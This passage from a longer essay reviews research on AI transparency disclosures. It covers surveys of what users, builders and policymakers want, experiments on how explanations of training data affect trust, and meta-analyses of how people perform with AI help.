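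She could avoid the second problem by also reading a random sample. If an undisclosed source supplied 1% of the documents, a sample of 500 would have only a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of missing it, provided she could recognise where each document came from. A single novel among billions of documents would almost certainly be missing from the sample, so its author would still need someone to search for it by name.

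## Surveys and experiments on the people who receive the information

Even a true and complete disclosure can be useless to a patient who never finds it or misreads it. Researchers have asked people what information they want from AI companies and run experiments to see what people do with it. Most people in these studies want the information and feel better informed when they get it, but there is much less evidence that they make better decisions.

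Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain and reads that its developer trained it on medical journals. She may immediately feel informed. Her trust is appropriate only if she relies on the chatbot more when it is right than when it is wrong. She makes a better decision if she goes to hospital when she needs to and stays at home when she doesn't.

People can make better decisions on average without getting any better at knowing when to trust a system. Say a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and chooses the opposite answer for the rest. She gets 62 questions right, 56 by accepting right answers and 6 by rejecting wrong ones. If an explanation persuades her to accept 80% of both kinds, she gets 68 right (64 + 4), but she now follows 16 wrong answers instead of 14.

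### What people say they want

Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI models or products) and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. They recruited 290 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through their professional networks. Most end-users came from Prolific, and most policymakers came from the professional networks. The paper is inconsistent about where most of the builders came from.

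Participants rated the importance of 13 features. Six were things a user might see while using a chatbot, such as cited sources or a confidence level. The other seven concerned the system and the company behind it, and included information about training data, independent audits and privacy policies. Participants also said whether an AI tool they used offered each feature. Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated

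gap = importance − 100 × yes ÷ (yes + no),

where "yes" and "no" are the numbers of people who gave each answer about availability.

| Group | Average importance | Average availability | Say current practice reflects their needs very well |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 82 | 47 | 28% |
| Builders | 84 | 65 | 53% |
| Policymakers | 83 | 60 | 49% |

The groups attach almost the same importance to transparency but differ widely in how much they think they have. Smith and colleagues link the difference to power, because builders have more influence over which features companies develop and how. Builders may also know where to look for information. 80% of builders said that their tool provided privacy information, compared with 66% of end-users. Since the major chatbots all have privacy policies, many of the end-users who said no had probably not found one. Both explanations could be true if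 companies write such documents mainly for people like their own staff.

Information about training data had one of the largest gaps in all three groups, and policymakers rated it significantly more important than the others did. But 112 of the 400 respondents could not say whether their tool provided it, compared with between 10 and 35 for the features that users see during a conversation. The formula excludes unsure respondents, which can make information look easier to find than it is. If half of the other 288 respondents had said yes, the formula would give an availability of 50%, although only 36% of the whole sample would have known of such information.

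Respondents who answered "no" were often close to the truth, because in January 2026, while the survey was running, the Dublin researchers could not find an EU summary from any of six leading developers. Earlier interviews also suggest that many people are unfamiliar with the subject. The end-users in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) did not know what data their tools were trained on, and they struggled most to judge how far to trust the tools.

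The average importance rating for every feature in every group was between 3.97 and 4.75 out of 5. Choices reveal more about priorities because participants can't select every feature. Smith and colleagues also showed participants a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole and asked which three features would be most useful. Of these participants, 74% chose an explanation and 64% chose sources, but only 20% chose information about training data. Results were similar for end-users who considered a question about a long headache, of whom 74% chose sources and 22% chose training data. Among builders choosing a model for a product, 31% chose training data. Training data may therefore matter more to someone selecting a system than to someone judging a single answer.

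These choices were still hypothetical, and the survey presented each feature as if it would be accurate. In the headache example, the explanation was that the chatbot had reviewed medical articles and health websites. Explanations from real chatbots often leave out what influenced their answers, and people might value explanations less if they knew this.

The sample also differs from the general public. Nearly half of the participants were between 25 and 34, about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, and 59% used generative AI every day. The 28% figure is therefore a poor estimate of satisfaction among all users. The difference between end-users and the other groups is more convincing because it is so large, though different recruitment methods could explain some of it.

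### Showing people facts about training data

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) turned the datasheets that Gebru and colleagues proposed for developers into questions and answers for the public. They interviewed 17 people about an early version, then tested an improved one on 27 others, nine of whom had some training in machine learning. Each participant read about four imaginary systems. The explanations for the bail recommendation and facial expression recognition systems contained warning signs, such as small samples and unbalanced demographics. Those for the university admissions and speech recognition systems described fairly balanced data.

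Participants trusted the systems with balanced data more, with a median trust score of 31 compared with 26.5 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. The median fairness score was 22.5 for the systems with balanced data and 17.5 for the others, on a scale from 4 to 28. Participants with training in machine learning did not give significantly different ratings from the rest.

The difference may be partly due to the systems themselves. Many people might distrust software that recommends bail regardless of its training data, and nobody in the study saw the bail system with balanced data. Nobody rated a system without an explanation either, so the study cannot show whether explanations raise or lower trust overall.

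In interviews afterwards, 22 of the 27 participants said their trust depended on the explanation's content. The other five trusted the systems more just because the organisation had provided an explanation, which is a poor reason, since a company can publish an explanation of a bad dataset. One participant lost confidence on learning that the developers had processed the data using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service for hiring people to do small online tasks, because they had assumed a clever algorithm did this. Human labelling is normal, so although this participant felt better informed, their judgement of the system was not necessarily more accurate.

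In *EXMOS* (2024), a study with healthcare experts, disclosing problems in the data increased trust in the predictions. The experts could also change the training data, so they may have trusted the system more because they could do something about its faults. A change in trust alone therefore does not show whether a disclosure has worked.

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared short and detailed versions of the same information in a study with 32 participants. Participants preferred the detailed version and reported more trust and a better understanding, although it took more mental effort. Hiding the details until a reader asked for them did not reliably reduce that effort.

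It is unclear whether the participants actually understood more. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt asked people to list each system's advantages and disadvantages, but found the answers hard to mark because people could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same facts. They warn that people may feel they understand a system more deeply than they do. They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed version and overlooked others, possibly because they were looking for facts that supported their first impression.

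### Whether people notice bad data

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tested what happens when facts about the data conflict with a system's performance. They recruited 430 people online and told them about an AI that reads emotions from faces, revealing only at the end that it did not exist. Participants saw a sample of labelled training images in which either all or only half the labels were correct. Some then saw the system classify four faces. In the fair version it got all four right, while in the biased version it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

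People who saw correct labels rated the training data about three points more credible on a seven-point scale, and this generally increased their trust in the system. After people saw the system perform in a biased way, the labels no longer affected whether they thought it was competent, but still affected how willing they were to act on its results. Chen and Sundar estimate that the greater credibility of well-labelled data raised this willingness by 1.4 to 1.8 points, even among people who had just seen the system misread both Black faces.

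That result should worry anyone who expects disclosure to make people more careful, and Chen and Sundar also warn of over-trust. But the study took about 10 minutes, and participants may have dismissed two errors as bad luck. Someone who relied on such a system at work for a month would see many more. Participants also reported only what they would be willing to do, with nothing at stake.

A company can also gain trust by showing that its data is diverse. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) describes an experiment with 597 people in which signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, were associated with higher trust and higher expectations of fairness. But as the bank example showed, data that represents everyone accurately can still produce a model that overstates one group's risk.

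Chen and Sundar then worked with Eunchae Jang to test whether people notice biased data before they see what a system does. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 769 participants. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the happy faces in the first experiment were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces. The third compared five mixtures of race and emotion and had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

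Most participants noticed no bias in the training images. Black participants were more likely to notice it, though often only when the unhappy faces were all Black. People mostly recognised bias once they saw the system make more mistakes on Black faces, and then they ignored the training data.

Anik and Bunt's participants, including beginners, could spot imbalances, probably because they saw bar charts of the demographics and a list of known problems, while participants in the later experiments had to find the pattern in a set of photographs. If so, an official summary with percentages would help ordinary readers more than a sample of the files would. An experiment could test this by showing the same dataset in both forms.

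One of Anik and Bunt's participants saw that most of the applicants in the admissions data came from Canada and concluded that the model would favour Canadians. The suspicion was reasonable, but confirming it would require testing the model's decisions.

### Explanations and decisions

Researchers have tested explanations of individual decisions more rigorously, and some measured what people did as well as what they felt. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants used models that worked identically. Some participants could see how the model calculated its predictions and others saw a black box. The researchers also varied the number of inputs.

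People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when this would have helped them, and seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes. The researchers suggest that participants had too much information to take in. Participants saw the model's real workings, so unfaithful explanations cannot be the cause. A loan officer might similarly be so busy checking how a model weighs income that she overlooks an impossible figure on the application.

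Simplifying a post hoc explanation may not solve the problem either. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate. Technical training only partly protects people. In a study cited by Smith and colleagues, data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP often gained a false sense of security from the charts.

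People can also judge fairness differently after reading the same explanation. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that these judgments depended on the style of the explanation, how much people already trusted such systems, and whether they thought it right to use a particular feature. Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Two applicants who learn that a bank considered their postcodes may understand the decision equally well and still disagree about whether banks should consider postcodes.

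The largest body of evidence concerns how well people perform with help from AI, whether or not the AI explains itself. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 370 results from 74 studies. The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is an automated version that updates itself as new studies appear. Both express results as

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation,

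with a small correction for sample size. For example, suppose people diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, an AI diagnoses 90% correctly, and people who use the AI get 85% right. The combination is better than the people but worse than the AI.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

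If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people working alone. The 2024 figures come mostly from non-generative AI, and their similarity to the newer figures suggests that the pattern is not limited to older systems. But results vary greatly between studies, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* allow a comparison with the AI alone.

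These averages show that people often fail to combine their own judgement with an AI's in the best way, but they don't isolate the effect of explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data to look for that effect, and found that explanations looked most promising when people also received feedback on the outcomes. This is plausible, because someone who finds out which answers were wrong can learn what explanations of wrong answers look like. The evidence comes from comparing studies that may also differ in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that test the idea directly.

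There is less evidence about explanations written by language models. Mayne and colleagues found that these explanations help readers predict a model's behaviour, but the readers in their main test were other AI models. Patients might do worse, particularly if they are frightened or in a hurry.

Some people also want explanations for something other than a better joint decision. CK wanted to contest the credit agency algorithm's result, not work with the algorithm. Neither meta-analysis measures how often an explanation leads someone to find an error and get it corrected, which would be the right measure in a case like hers.

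### Who reads disclosures

Critics of mandatory disclosure object that most people will ignore the information, but experiments on disclosure ask participants to read it. The 27 people who tested Anik and Bunt's improved version in 2021 spent an average of 31 minutes reading about the four systems and answering questions, which few people would do before asking a chatbot a health question.

Privacy notices support the objection. Mei and colleagues describe how companies write them in legal language and ask users to accept or decline. Users may accept without understanding because they have no real alternative, and some wrongly conclude that they are in control. Documents about AI reach even fewer people. In Smith and colleagues' survey, only 32% of end-users had heard of or used model cards. The figure for system cards, which are similar documents about a whole system, was 29%.

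Supporters of disclosure reply that most people don't have to read it, provided that journalists, researchers and regulators do so for them. The survey offers some support, since between 68% and 76% of builders and policymakers knew of these documents. But they may not have read them, and people who work on AI policy are likely to have heard of model cards anyway. Better evidence comes from a small group in Dublin that has read and graded dozens of EU summaries, so anyone can now look up a letter grade in a few seconds.

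Business customers may be another important audience. The share of builders in the survey who picked at least one feature about the system or the company behind it rose from 56% when they judged a chatbot's answer to 77% when they chose a model for a product. A firm about to sign a large contract can refuse to buy until the seller answers its questions, which a single user cannot do. Anik and Bunt also suggest studying journalists and the people who buy systems for organisations, though their participants took the role of end-users.

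The reply works well for questions that have the same answer for everyone. If a summary names a pirated library, one journalist can tell every author whose books are in it. But no journalist will check whether a developer used one patient's forum post, so the reply works badly for personal questions like that. It also depends on the disclosure containing something to find. Johnston read Anthropic's statement under the California law closely and mainly found gaps.

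Disclosure can also create misplaced trust even when experts read it. Five of Anik and Bunt's 27 participants trusted a system more because an explanation existed, and a company could gain trust in the same way by publishing a vague summary that hardly anyone opens. A critic's poor grade would correct this only if the people who had been reassured saw it. Researchers could test that by showing users a company's summary, with or without its grade, then recording which chatbot they choose and how often they follow its wrong answers.
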